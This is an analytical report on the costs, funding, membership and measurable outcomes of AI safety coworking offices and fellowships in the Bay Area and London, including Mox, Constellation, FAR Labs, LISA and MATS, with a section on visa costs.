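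Chris Leong, a small donor, objected to some of Mox's potential tenants. Mox had talked to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, about taking an office. Some of Epoch's staff then left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. Leong argued that safety researchers who shared a building with such people might let slip ideas that would help make AI more capable. Chen replied that both organisations had gone elsewhere, but that he would have been happy to work with them because he thought there were many ways to do good. The worry also applies to free offices, but operators who need the rent have more reason to overlook it.

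Mox tries to limit the problem by charging less than the market rate so it can choose tenants for their work instead of taking the highest bidder. Donations make up the difference. Some users describe clear benefits. The head of Seldon Lab, which runs a programme for AI safety start-ups, said that Mox had let it set up quickly in San Francisco when it might otherwise have defaulted to Berkeley. The founder of the robot company found Mox more useful than the start-up programme Y Combinator because so many interesting people came through. These comments come from a fundraising page, where dissatisfied former members are unlikely to write.

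### Whether Mox broke even

Mox earned about $600,000 in its first year, when it was spending at a rate of roughly $1.2 million a year. In early 2026 it expected revenue to grow by $10,000 to $15,000 a month for another three to six months, and costs to settle at $150,000 to $160,000 a month. It expected to be self-sustaining by the end of 2026.

That was possible but far from certain. Starting from $100,000, the projected growth would bring monthly revenue to between $130,000 and $190,000. Mox would break even only if the growth lasted about four months at the faster rate, or five to six at the slower one. Its full-year budget for 2026 still showed a loss, with $1.4 million in revenue and $1.5 million in costs.

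No result seems to be public. In late November 2026, Mox's fundraising page still showed the early projections and no actual figures for the year. In March, Mox had met its target of raising $450,000, enough to cover a gap of $30,000 a month for 15 months. It also planned to keep raising money every year for building improvements, so further appeals to donors wouldn't mean it had missed its target.

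### Cost per member and cost per daily user

Mox's $130,000 a month comes to about $710 for each of its 183 members, or $2,000 for each of the 65 people (the midpoint of its range) there on a typical day.

The Lightcone Offices had no paying members, and Lightcone counted keycard visitors by the week instead of the day. The closest equivalent to members is the roughly 100 people with lasting access, at a cost of about $1,160 each. The number of daily users is much less certain but was probably about 30 to 40, since the critic who compared the office with Europe assumed 30 full-time workers and Lightcone estimated that it had bought about 40 desks.

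| | Lightcone Offices (one floor) | Mox (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | $116,000 | $130,000 |
| Monthly cost to donors | $116,000 | $30,000 |
| People with regular access | About 100 | 183 |
| Cost per person with access | $1,160 | $710 |
| Daily users | Perhaps 30 to 40 | 50 to 80 |
| Cost per daily user | $2,900 to $3,900 | $1,600 to $2,600 |
| Donors' cost per daily user | $2,900 to $3,900 | $375 to $600 |

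Mox is cheaper than the Lightcone Offices on every comparable item, although the Lightcone figures include free food. The choice of denominator matters more when comparing a shared office with a private one. Mox seems to cost less than half of the $20,000 a year for a private desk and meals if the figure used is $710 a month ($8,500 a year), but it costs more if the figure is $2,000 a month ($24,000 a year).

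An office can lower its cost per member by signing up people who rarely come. If Mox doubled its membership and the same 65 people came each day, its cost per member would fall to $355, but no more work would get done there. Cost per daily user is the fairer measure for an organisation that needs its staff at their desks five days a week.

Occasional visitors have some value if the purpose is to help people meet, but members can meet only on days when both are in. If all 65 daily users were members and came at random, any two members would be there together on about one day in eight. Cost per member therefore exaggerates the amount of contact the money buys, while cost per daily user leaves out the people who come only for events. Mox expected programmes and events to bring in 30% of its revenue in 2026. Deducting 30% of the cost to allow for them gives $1,400 a month per daily user, or $16,800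 a year, slightly less than the cost of a private desk and meals. This deduction is probably too large, because some programme participants are presumably among the daily users.

Cost per daily user should fall as Mox fills up. Its target for 2026 was 120 to 150 daily users and more than 300 members. At $160,000 a month, meeting that target would bring the monthly cost to about $1,070 to $1,330 per daily user, and at most $530 per member.

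A nonprofit renting a desk at Mox only needs to compare the $800 price with its alternatives. A donor who pays for the whole office, as Lightcone's donors did, needs to know how much more its users achieve there. The published accounts include testimonials and attendance figures but no measure of research output. An office costing $24,000 would pay for itself if it raised output by about 7% for a researcher who costs $367,000 a year before desk and meals, or by 30% for an independent researcher living on an $80,000 grant.

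## Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley

After the Lightcone Offices closed in March 2023, AI safety researchers in Berkeley still had two shared offices downtown, Constellation and FAR Labs. Constellation now hosts more than 200 people a week and has relied mainly on grants. FAR Labs, which opened that month, has about 40 members, and its operator wants their dues to cover the office's running costs.

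### From a Redwood project to a separate nonprofit

The Constellation coworking space began as a project of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on managing AI systems that might act against human interests. In June 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a $3 million grant for the space. People from about 20 organisations worked there, including some of the funder's staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*.

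Constellation became a separate nonprofit in 2023, and Redwood transferred $4.3 million in grant money and other assets to it, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a summary of Constellation's first tax filing. Redwood's 2024 filing, republished by the data site Siviq, shows that it transferred another $250,000 and about $430,000 of improvements to leased space to Constellation. The two organisations remained close, and LucidoData's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists 2024 salaries from Constellation for two people who also served as Redwood's board chair and treasurer.

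Constellation has grown quickly. An older job notice, Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, reported over 100 users a week on five floors of an office building. Two others, *Events Coordinator* and *Director of Site Services*, reported over 200 a week, from dozens of organisations across nonprofits, academia, industry and government. Hundreds more researchers make shorter visits each year. LegalTech Roles' *Constellation Brands* gives a figure of over 250, but this jobs page confuses the research centre with a drinks company, so its figure is less reliable. Constellation had 13 employees in 2023 and about 49 by the time it advertised for a site director.

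Much of that growth has gone into programmes. The Astra Fellowship pairs newer researchers with senior advisers for five months. Visiting Fellows come for three to six months to do their own work. An incubator gives new organisations office space, help with operations and introductions to experts. Constellation also supports fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI and arranges briefings on AI risk for senior decision-makers. Of the 34 staff listed on Constellation's website, 16 run programmes and events or help organisations grow, while only four look after the building, though the list leaves out most of the kitchen team.

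### The cost per weekly user

Coefficient Giving later added $3.2 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support*. In June 2024 it recommended two more grants, totalling $16.75 million, for programmes and their operating expenses, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*. The four grants come to almost $23 million.

Constellation spent $2.81 million in 2023, probably over only part of the year. Its two best-paid officers received between a third and a half of their 2024 pay, which suggests that the new nonprofit had a payroll for only four to six months. At that rate, a full year would have cost $6 million to $8 million.

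Constellation took in $12.6 million in 2024, or $13.1 million according to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*. Some of that money may have been for later years, so revenue is a poor guide to spending. The balance sheet doesn't help either, because Constellation's assets rose by $13.8 million that year. This is more than its whole revenue, so the rise must include something besides unspent income, possibly a long lease, which American accounting rules treat as an asset.

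Cause IQ gives no separate figure for rent, so this is a rough estimate of the office's cost. If Constellation has 150 square feet for each of 200 weekly users, or 30,000 square feet, rent at the Berkeley list price of about $42 a square foot is $1.26 million a year. A director earning $180,000 to $240,000 leads a site team of about 11 people, who handle IT, security, the building and catering. If the team members earn $90,000 on average, and taxes and benefits add a fifth, staff cost about $1.44 million including the director. Ingredients for two meals a day, at $20 a person for 120 people on 230 days a year, add $550,000. The total is about $3.25 million before furniture, cleaning and building work.

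| Basis | Annual amount | Per weekly user (250 to 200 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2023, probably part of a year | $2.8 million | $11,200 to $14,100 |
| Spending in 2023, scaled to a full year | $6 million to $8 million | $24,000 to $40,000 |
| Revenue in 2024 | $12.6 million | $50,400 to $63,000 |
| Estimated cost of the office alone | $3.25 million | $13,000 to $16,300 |

The first three rows cover programmes as well as the office, and they divide older funding by a more recent number of users. There may have been half as many users in 2023. The office alone costs an estimated $1,080 to $1,350 a month per weekly user, close to the $1,160 a month that Lightcone spent per person with long-term access to its old office, where food was also free.

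The programmes can cost more than the building. An Astra fellow in 2026 received $8,400 a month for living costs and about $15,000 a month for compute, according to *Astra Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board. Over five months that comes to about $117,000, before the cost of a desk or a research manager. Twenty-four such fellows would cost as much as Constellation's total spending in 2023. Visiting Fellows cost much less because they get travel, housing and weekday meals but no pay, according to *Visiting Fellow*, a listing on the same board. Six months in a one-bedroom at Berkeley's median rent would cost $13,680. Dividing Constellation's whole budget by the number of people in the building may therefore reflect the cost of fellowships more than that of desks.

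### FAR Labs

FAR Labs had around 30 members about six months after FAR.AI opened it, most of them from four anchor organisations. In *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, FAR.AI then invited applications from one to three more organisations and a handful of independent researchers. FAR.AI was aiming for 40 to 50 members, and the space had more than 40 by the time it advertised for a manager in 2025, according to FAR.AI's *Co-working Space Manager*. FAR.AI had more than 30 staff by then, so they may fill many of the desks.

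In the announcement, FAR.AI described the office as running "at cost/a slight loss". Dues covered day-to-day costs, and grants were to pay for programmes, workshops and outside visitors. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, visitors can now stay free for up to four weeks, and FAR.AI prices longer memberships to cover operating costs. *Programs* doesn't give the price.

A Berkeley desk at list rent, with meals at $40 a day, costs $15,100 to $16,000 a year. The manager's salary of $90,000 to $125,000, spread over 40 members, adds $2,250 to $3,125. Together these suggest a price of roughly $17,400 to $19,100 a year, or $1,450 to $1,600 a month, about twice Mox's price for a desk without free meals.

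FAR Labs has received more grant money than its emphasis on dues might suggest. Coefficient Giving first recommended $280,000 for the office, according to Good Ventures. In 2024 it recommended another $1.7 million over three years, or about $567,000 a year. That is about $14,000 a year for each of 40 members, roughly three-quarters of the estimated running cost. Some of the 2024 grant probably pays for the office itself, since Open Philanthropy's list of related grants gives its title as "FAR Labs Office Space (2024)". If the whole sum went on programmes and visitors, FAR Labs would be running a lot of them for an office of its size.

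### Grants or dues

Constellation receives large grants, but it also earned $1.06 million from services in 2023, equal to 38% of its spending that year. Membership dues probably made up part of this. In 2024 Redwood spent less than $8,000 on premises and $121,359 on membership dues. Its filing doesn't list the recipient, but Redwood kept its books at Constellation's address, so Constellation is the most likely recipient. Divided among Redwood's six employees, the dues come to about $20,000 each, the same as a private desk and meals in San Francisco. The price per person would be lower if Redwood's contractors also had desks.

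Both offices are therefore funded by grants and fees. Many of the fees probably also come from Coefficient Giving, which makes grants to the nonprofits that pay them.

The main difference is who decides whether the office is worth the money. An organisation that pays $18,000 a year for a researcher's place will notice if the researcher mostly works from home, and can spend the money on compute instead. With a grant, a few people at the funder make that judgement for everyone. In Constellation's case, some of the funder's staff also worked in the office. They knew it first-hand, which is useful, but also had a personal reason to want it to stay open.

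Dues also have a weakness, because a team deciding whether to join will count the help it expects to receive but has little reason to count the help it would give people from other organisations. If much of an office's value comes from knowledge spillover, some teams will stay away even though their presence would be worth more than the desk costs. This is a good argument for a subsidy, especially for visitors. A doctoral student who comes for four weeks may bring a useful result from a distant university, but probably can't pay $1,500 for the month.

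The two offices also face different financial risks. Constellation could lose most of its income if one funder withdrew. FAR Labs had four anchor organisations in 2023. If they were similar in size, losing one would have cut the office's dues by up to a quarter while its rent stayed the same.

### Who gets in

Constellation offers short visits and ongoing access to "select individuals and teams" working on AI safety, according to its home page. People without an invitation can apply to its fellowships. Visiting Fellows can come from any country but must be there at least three days a week, and Constellation expects them to work full-time on one of its focus areas. Anyone actively working on AI safety, including governance, advocacy and fundraising, can apply to FAR Labs, but organisations have priority over independent researchers.

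Lightcone's organisers came to regret giving so much weight to people's standing in the community. Constellation faces a similar risk, perhaps a greater one, because grantmakers have worked in the building. A researcher with access can explain an idea to a grantmaker over lunch and hear objections immediately, while an equally good researcher without access has to send a written application. Members may also start to agree with one another too readily if the office keeps choosing people they already respect.

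FAR.AI's announcement partly addresses this worry by basing membership on what people work on and promising a space that is "welcoming to many viewpoints". The membership rule is sensible, although somebody still has to judge which work counts as AI safety. Giving priority to organisations also disadvantages independent researchers, who have no colleagues of their own and may need an office most.

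Constellation defends its model by arguing that a permanent workspace builds trust, because relationships and conversations can develop over time in a way they can't at a conference. This is a reasonable argument for being selective, since researchers from competing companies are unlikely to discuss unfinished work in a room that anyone can enter. It is a weaker argument for any particular method of selection. Constellation also holds events for people who don't work there, including a workshop for industry professionals in November 2025, according to Constellation's *Network & Research*. These events reach more people, but visiting for a day offers much less than working there regularly.

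### Hires, new organisations and joint papers

Constellation believes it has the "strongest and highest-output network of AI safety researchers in the world". Its most concrete evidence is that dozens of people from its past programmes have taken safety jobs at employers such as METR, Redwood, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the American and British government institutes. One former Astra fellow now works at Constellation.

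Constellation's evidence about its effect on research is less specific. Many researchers have told Constellation that collaborating there improved their work or even changed its direction, according to *Constellation Institute, Inc*, a fundraising page. An invitation to Visiting Fellows in CS@USC Newsletter's *[PhD] Berkeley AI Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) calls a visit an excellent way to start new collaborations, but gives no number of joint papers. Constellation also describes its incubator without saying how many organisations would not exist without it.

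FAR.AI claims that bringing people together at FAR Labs speeds up research and helps ideas and partnerships flourish. Its job notice mentions more than 40 papers, but FAR.AI's own staff produced them, so they aren't evidence of collaboration between members of the office.

The testimonials on Constellation's website mostly describe the people who work there. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, praises the lunch conversations. Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, the organisation that started Constellation, calls it the place with the highest density of AI safety talent. Both may be right, but sharing an office with talented people can still have little effect on the work researchers produce.

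The hiring record is hard to interpret because Constellation selects people who are likely to succeed. Suppose 40 of 50 fellows find safety jobs, and 30 of them would have found one anyway, perhaps through MATS. The fellowship is then responsible for ten careers. If employers would have filled those ten posts with people nearly as good, the gain to the field is smaller still. Astra fellows also receive a mentor and $117,000 in stipend and compute, so even clear evidence that the fellowship made them better researchers wouldn't show how much the Berkeley office contributed.

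Joint papers are also hard to interpret, because people who want to work together have a reason to choose the same office. Researchers who say Constellation changed their direction offer better evidence, because they can compare their current work with what they had planned. But they don't know whom they would have met elsewhere, and a new direction may be worse than the old one.

Both offices plan to measure how well they serve their users. FAR.AI expects its manager to track use of the space and member satisfaction, and Constellation expects its site director to be responsible for user satisfaction and system reliability. These measures can reveal a badly run office, but people may be satisfied because of perks such as free lunch that don't help their research.

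A lottery would provide better evidence. Constellation could admit its clear favourites, draw lots among applicants it found equally promising, and compare the winners with the losers two years later. Economists have already used a similar method, studying a coworking building that assigned rooms to start-ups at random. But few people would take part in Constellation's lottery. If 12 of 20 winners and 9 of 20 losers were doing safety research after two years, the difference could easily be due to chance.

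Many applicants who lost the lottery would go to FAR Labs, MATS or an AI company, so the results would compare Constellation with those places rather than with working alone. That may be the more useful comparison for a funder, because applicants this promising usually have other options.

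## The London Initiative for Safe AI

London's closest equivalent to Constellation or FAR Labs is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office near Old Street, just north of the financial district. It grew out of the MATS training programme, whose co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, helped found it. In spring 2023, other people working on AI safety began using the MATS trainees' workspace in Moorgate. LISA opened that September. The group moved from Moorgate to Whitechapel and then to its current building in Shoreditch, according to *BlueDot Leaving Party*, an invitation from BlueDot Impact, one of the first members.

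LISA's founding members included BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception; and Leap Labs, a start-up that studies how models work internally. By early 2025 people from more than 50 other organisations and universities also used the office, according to LISA's advertisement for a chief executive. Training programmes use desks for weeks at a time. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires, and LASR Labs puts people in teams of three or four to write a paper in 13 weeks.

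Residents get a desk they can use at any hour, meeting rooms, lunch and dinner, and help with immigration, housing and paperwork. LISA also holds talks. More than 120 people signed up for one with the philosopher Will MacAskill, according to its events calendar.

When LISA opened, short-term visitors paid nothing, and long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances. LISA invited anyone who couldn't pay to get in touch anyway. This didn't entirely solve the problem of useful people being unable to afford the fees. In LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, one MATS trainee complained that the fees were high and deterred many people.

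LISA's later *Membership overview* describes two kinds of membership. Organisations can reserve desks and private offices, and individuals can become visiting members, which suits people whose main workplace is elsewhere. An independent researcher who wants a desk every day fits neither category well, although LISA's mission is to support individual researchers as well as small organisations.

### The founders' case for London

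LISA's founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, argued that the field was training more people than employers could hire. Those who ended up working alone had nobody to criticise their ideas and few ways to meet a co-founder. That problem has probably grown, since more than 2,000 people may finish safety fellowships in 2026. This argument supports opening a shared office anywhere, so the founders also gave five reasons for choosing London.

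Their first argument for London was the presence of the AI companies. It was the only city outside the Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. All four are still there, and OpenAI and Anthropic are planning much larger offices around King's Cross, two Underground stops from Old Street. This argument is stronger than it was in 2023, although most of OpenAI's London staff aren't researchers.

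More jobs at AI companies also make LISA's best researchers more likely to leave. The founders expected this and counted a safety job at an AI company as a success. But they also wanted to support research that the companies neglect, which is harder if the companies hire the people doing it.

The founders also believed that London had many capable people who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. There is demand for training in London. ARENA received 571 applications for its course at LISA in May and June 2026, up from about 370 for the previous one, and 27 people started. But some came from the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, and people may take a five-week course in London for reasons other than being unable to move to California. London is also not cheap for people who do come. LASR Labs pays £11,000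 for 13 weeks, and three months at the average London rent would take about £7,050 of that.

LISA was also close to government. Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the AI Safety Institute, and the founders wrote that policymakers and researchers were all within 30 minutes of one another. This proximity has had some practical benefits. A civil servant regularly worked at LISA while collaborating with BlueDot, and LASR has recruited research supervisors from the institute.

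However, British officials have less influence over American companies than American officials do. Apollo planned to open a Washington office in June 2026 because of growing interest from the US government, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). The British institute's own plan for a San Francisco office also weakens this part of the case. The 30-minute travel time applies only to offices, not homes. ARENA housed its 2026 participants in Canary Wharf, a 40-minute commute from LISA.

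Easier immigration was the fourth reason. LASR can use a visa scheme called Government Authorised Exchange to bring in participants who have no right to work in Britain. This matters most for short programmes and for people who can't get an American visa, and less for an established employer such as Apollo, which sponsors visas in both countries.

The last reason was travel. In a forum comment about the move to Old Street, LISA pointed to nearby stations with trains to Cambridge and the continent, and to Paddington for Oxford. London works well as a meeting place, and more than 200 researchers, policymakers and others attended FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Short stays at LISA can also be useful. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Joseph Miller of FAR.AI describes questioning Arthur Conmy in person about a paper Miller was trying to build on. This is a good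 argument for an office that visitors can use, but it also suggests that researchers who live somewhere cheaper could get some of London's benefits from occasional trips.

The founders added that nobody had invested much in shared facilities for the field in London, and that no other office there was reserved for people working on AI safety. LISA now has some competition, since GovAI, an AI policy research group, experimented with offering shared desks in a new London office in 2025.

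### What LISA costs

Coefficient Giving has been LISA's main known funder, with four known grants. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records the last of them.

| Date | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | General support |
| March 2024 | £640,000 over two years | Shared office |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | General support |

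Together, the grants total about $3.4 million, or 15% of what the same funder has given Constellation. Lightspeed Grants also helped pay for LISA's first six months. No later grant seems to be public.

The best guide to costs is a funding request that LISA posted on Manifund, a donation website, after those six months. LISA asked for $1.22 million a year to cover its staff and a basic office with room for 120 researchers. Adding subsidised places for individuals and new organisations brought the total to $2.28 million. A third version, for $3.74 million, also included ten research fellowships at about $100,000 each.

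LISA publishes no attendance figures, so the last column of this table assumes that 80 people use the office.

| Budget | Yearly cost | Per person, 120 users | Per person, 80 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic office | $1.22 million | $10,200 | $15,300 |
| With subsidised places | $2.28 million | $19,000 | $28,500 |

A full basic office would cost about $850 a month per user, between Mox's $710 per member and the $1,160 Lightcone spent per person with regular access. With the subsidies, the cost is close to the $20,000 a year a San Francisco nonprofit spends on a private desk and meals. The real cost could be higher, because LISA didn't say whether these budgets were before or after members' payments.

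LISA's grants suggest that it has operated between the two budgets. If the March 2025 grant was meant to last one year, LISA had about £1.6 million from Coefficient Giving for that year, including half of the two-year grant. If it was meant to last two years, the figure was about £950,000 a year. The range is roughly $1.2 million to $2.1 million a year, excluding any dues or other donations.

The official records don't narrow this down. Endole's summary of the company accounts, *Safe Ai London Ltd*, shows that LISA had five employees, net assets of £303,000 and £26,000 in cash at the end of June 2024. The cash would have covered about ten days at the basic budget, although the £563,600 grant followed in July. The accounts omit turnover, as small companies' accounts often do. LISA became a registered charity in January 2025, but its entry in the Charity Commission's register, *SAFE AI LONDON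 LTD*, lists no income or spending.

Nobody outside LISA can therefore tell how much of its income comes from dues. In 2025 it advertised for a chief executive, at £95,000 to £125,000 a year, to find new donors and develop other sources of revenue, so it evidently wanted to rely less on its existing donors.

### Hires, referrals and papers

Hoagy Cunningham gives the most detailed account of the office's value. Cunningham had been doing independent research in the British Library, hardly speaking to anyone there, before starting to use the Moorgate workspace in about April 2023. Conversations at the workspace gave Cunningham an idea, and an email about it led to Lee Sharkey, who had already made progress in the same direction but had no time to continue. Cunningham took over the work with Sharkey as mentor. This led to an influential paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a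 model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and then to a job offer from Anthropic.

Cunningham guessed that the chance of getting into MATS without the office would have been 50%, and thought the job offer would have been unlikely at that point. The office probably did make a difference. One step along the way was an email that anyone could have sent from the library, but Cunningham might never have thought of sending it there.

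LISA's funding request lists that paper and four others by people who mainly worked at its offices. Four of the five came out in September 2023, the month LISA opened, so most of the work must have been done earlier. The papers are some evidence that giving researchers a shared room in London helps, but very little evidence of what the later, larger office has added.

Sohaib Imran, a Lancaster University researcher working remotely, estimated that LISA had raised their productivity by nearly 50%. If that is right, even a place costing $19,000 a year would pay for itself if the researcher's work is worth at least $38,000 a year. But Imran had found it hard to work without colleagues nearby, and an ordinary shared office might have provided part of that gain for less money.

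Employers gave more specific examples in testimonials LISA collected in late 2023. Leap Labs' first full-time research hire was a former ARENA participant whom its founder had met in the office. A MATS trainee took a job at another member organisation. BlueDot found extra teachers at short notice for workshops with the British government. Leap Labs said members could often refer one another to the right people in government and at other labs.

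These employers know how they met the people they hired, so their accounts are better evidence than general praise. However, they might have found equally good people by advertising.

ARENA's 2026 survey is more systematic. All 26 people who finished the course rated the value of being at LISA, giving it an average of 9.4 out of 10. Participants repeatedly said they had learned most about the field over shared lunches and dinners. Four found the office so crowded that it affected their concentration.

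Six of the 26 had safety jobs waiting for them, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came directly from being at ARENA or LISA. That is a useful result for five weeks, although neither had yet led to a job. It is difficult to divide the credit between ARENA and LISA, because ARENA also arranged careers talks by staff of MATS and Apollo. Apollo's office was in the same building, which may have made at least one of those talks easier to arrange.

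### Founding members and San Francisco

Apollo, BlueDot and Leap Labs said in 2023 testimonials that they intended to stay at LISA. All three have since set up in San Francisco as well, and BlueDot has moved most of its staff there.

BlueDot raised $25 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 8 people to more than 25 within a year, according to BlueDot Impact's job advertisement *Head of Operations*. It also planned a programme to host 10 to 20 founders of new organisations at a time. That programme may partly explain the move, since the Bay Area has far more AI investors and start-ups than London.

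According to Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo first took its own office in LISA's building, where its staff could presumably still meet LISA's other users. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, which it said would make it easier to grow (Apollo Research, 2026). By May it was still hiring researchers in London, but it had three people in San Francisco and wanted more than ten by the end of the year. It probably wanted to be nearer its customers, since it tests models for the leading AI companies and now sells software for monitoring AI coding agents.

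Leap Labs may not have left LISA. Its *Senior ML Researcher* describes a team of eight based in London and San Francisco, with an "Old Street office" that could be a room at LISA or separate premises.

LISA set out to help small organisations mature, so it can reasonably count outgrowing the building as a success. But San Francisco attracted all three organisations as they developed, which is less encouraging for the founders' case for London. As far as is known, none has left London completely, though BlueDot came close.

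The departures also matter for LISA's finances. A member that has just raised $25 million can pay full price for its desks, which helps cover the cost of people who can't. The crowding in June 2026 suggests LISA has little trouble filling its space, and both ARENA and LASR ran programmes there that year. But ARENA has relied on money from Coefficient Giving, so if programmes like it replace members like BlueDot, LISA will depend even more on a single funder.

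## Organisations that work in both the Bay Area and London

Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot started in London and added San Francisco as they grew. MATS runs its research fellowship in Berkeley and London at the same time, so it pays for offices, housing and staff in both places. Having both sites lets it use mentors who live in either region and host fellows in London if they can't get an American visa.

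### How MATS divides its fellows

The city where a MATS fellow works depends mainly on their mentor. Applicants choose research streams, each led by one or more mentors, and the match uses rankings from both sides. According to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a partly AI-generated listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, most fellows in summer 2026 were due to work in Berkeley, but some could work from London because a few mentors lived in Britain. Fellows who get an extension can then continue their research in London.

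The autumn fellowship lasted ten weeks. In its call for applications, MATS offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for compute in both cities. The winter fellowship, which starts in January 2027, offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute. If the compute allowance is still $8,000 a month, it covers three months, and the stipend has risen by 28% to $6,400 a month. Housing and food are free, and MATS pays for travel.

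MATS's published terms don't include a total cost per fellow. This estimate for three months in Berkeley uses the rents and meal prices from earlier sections.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $19,200 | MATS's winter terms |
| Compute | $24,000 | MATS's winter terms |
| Housing | $6,840 | Median rent for a new one-bedroom tenancy |
| Food | $3,600 | $40 a day for 90 days |
| Desk | $1,600 | A quarter of a year at list rent |
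| Travel | $2,000 | One return trip |
| Total | $57,240 | |

The real figure is higher, because the table leaves out research managers, the staff who select applicants, and any payment to mentors. Short furnished lets also cost more than ordinary tenancies, although shared housing would cost less. Even so, MATS seems cheaper than Constellation's Astra Fellowship, with stipend and compute coming to $14,400 a month compared with about $23,400 at Astra.

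Only housing, food and the desk, about a fifth of the estimated cost, depend on local prices. If these cost 20% more in London, the total would rise by $2,400, or 4%. The location premium for a permanent researcher is much larger because their salary also depends on the city.

The size of each group probably matters more than the city. Suppose staff at the London site cost $300,000 a year, however many fellows it hosts. That adds $5,000 per fellow with 60 fellows a year, but $15,000 with 20, about a quarter of the estimate above. A small second site is therefore expensive unless it brings in mentors or fellows whom the first site couldn't get.

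### Whether Berkeley fellows do better

MATS reports that 75% of people who finished its programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Its autumn call gives 80% for those who finished before 2025, perhaps because they have had longer to find jobs. MATS doesn't break either figure down by city.

A simple comparison of fellows by city would be misleading because London and Berkeley fellows have different mentors and often different research topics. Someone who spends the summer in Berkeley and the extension in London would also belong in both groups.

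Fellows who go to London because they couldn't get an American visa would make a better comparison. MATS chose them for Berkeley, and their visa problems had little to do with their ability as researchers. If they later did as well as the fellows who got to Berkeley, that would suggest the city matters less than the selection, stipend and mentoring. However, there would be few of them, they might work with their mentors by video call, and the visa problems that kept them out of Berkeley could later keep them out of American jobs.

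GovAI, which trains people for policy work as well as research, held its three-month fellowship in London and Washington rather than the Bay Area in 2025, with a record 74 participants over the year, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Former participants in its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British AI Security Institute. GovAI planned to expand in Washington in 2026, which makes sense for a programme that places people in government.

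### The British institute's San Francisco office

The UK AI Security Institute announced its San Francisco office in May 2024, when it had just over 30 technical staff. It said the office was meant to help it hire more top talent, work closely with its American counterpart, and have more contact with AI researchers generally.

It is unclear whether the office opened. The institute's organisational news through December 2025 includes two annual reviews, a research agenda and a new agreement with Google DeepMind, but no post announcing an opening. The institute could have placed a few people in San Francisco without publicising it, but it would probably have announced a substantial team, since it announced the plan so prominently.

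The institute achieved some of its aims without a well-publicised San Francisco office. In April 2024 it had already agreed with its American counterpart to test models together and exchange staff. By the end of that year, the two had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American institute was part of a standards agency based in Maryland, so a San Francisco office would have been of limited help in working with it. In London, the British institute had hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had priority access to leading models.

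A San Francisco office might still have helped the institute hire people who wouldn't leave California, but it couldn't have guaranteed access to models. When Anthropic declined to submit a model in September 2026, the institute had no power to insist, wherever its staff were based.

### Visas as a cost of location

Visa rules may prevent some recruits from working in the city that is cheapest for others. MATS pays for fellows who need one to get a J-1, an American visa for people on exchange and training programmes. Mox has also used the J-1. The government's fees are a few hundred dollars, but each applicant also needs an approved sponsor, which usually charges more than that. Some J-1 holders must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an ordinary American work visa, depending on their nationality, their field and who paid for the visit.

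MATS uses London as a fallback for fellows who can't get an American visa, but a fellow from India or Brazil still needs permission to work in Britain. In its autumn call, MATS promises immigration support only for the Berkeley office. LASR Labs' solution is the Government Authorised Exchange visa. For a stay of under six months, it costs a few hundred pounds, and the visitor doesn't pay the annual charge for using the health service.

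The two countries' visa rules differ most for permanent posts. The usual American route for a skilled employee is the H-1B visa. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The immigration agency later said the fee didn't apply to most people already in the country who were changing from another visa. Employers can request a national-interest exemption, but the agency said it would grant these extremely rarely. A federal judge upheld the fee that December. The order was set to lapse in September 2026 unless the president extended it, so employers hiring for 2027 will need to check whether it still applies.

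An H-1B initially lasts up to three years. Spread over that period, the fee would add about $33,000, or 9%, to the $387,000 a year that a San Francisco researcher costs before compute. If the researcher left after a year, it would add 26%. Nonprofits whose main work is research can avoid the annual H-1B lottery, but not the fee.

Because people already in the country are exempt from the fee, foreign fellows in Berkeley can be cheaper for a US employer to hire than those in London. Suppose METR wants to hire two MATS fellows who aren't American, one in Berkeley on a J-1 visa and one in London. While the fee applies, METR could hire the Berkeley fellow without paying it, provided that the two-year rule doesn't apply and the agency approves the change of visa. METR would owe $100,000 for the London fellow, nearly twice the estimated cost of the fellowship itself.

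An employer with offices in both countries can also use the L-1 visa to transfer managers and staff with specialised knowledge from its foreign office. They must have worked for the company abroad for at least a year. The L-1 has no lottery, and the $100,000 fee doesn't apply. Apollo could use it to move experienced London staff to San Francisco. The visa is more useful to Apollo than to a nonprofit because Apollo is now a for-profit company and would have to enter the H-1B lottery.

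Britain charges much less. At the rates in force at the start of 2026, a charity that sponsored a researcher for three years paid £1,440 in skills charges and £525 for a certificate. The researcher had to pay a £3,105 health charge and £769 for the visa application, unless the employer offered to cover them. The total was about £5,800 ($7,600). A large company paid about £2,500 more. Researchers with a strong record can instead apply for a Global Talent visa, which needs no sponsoring employer and lets them change jobs freely.

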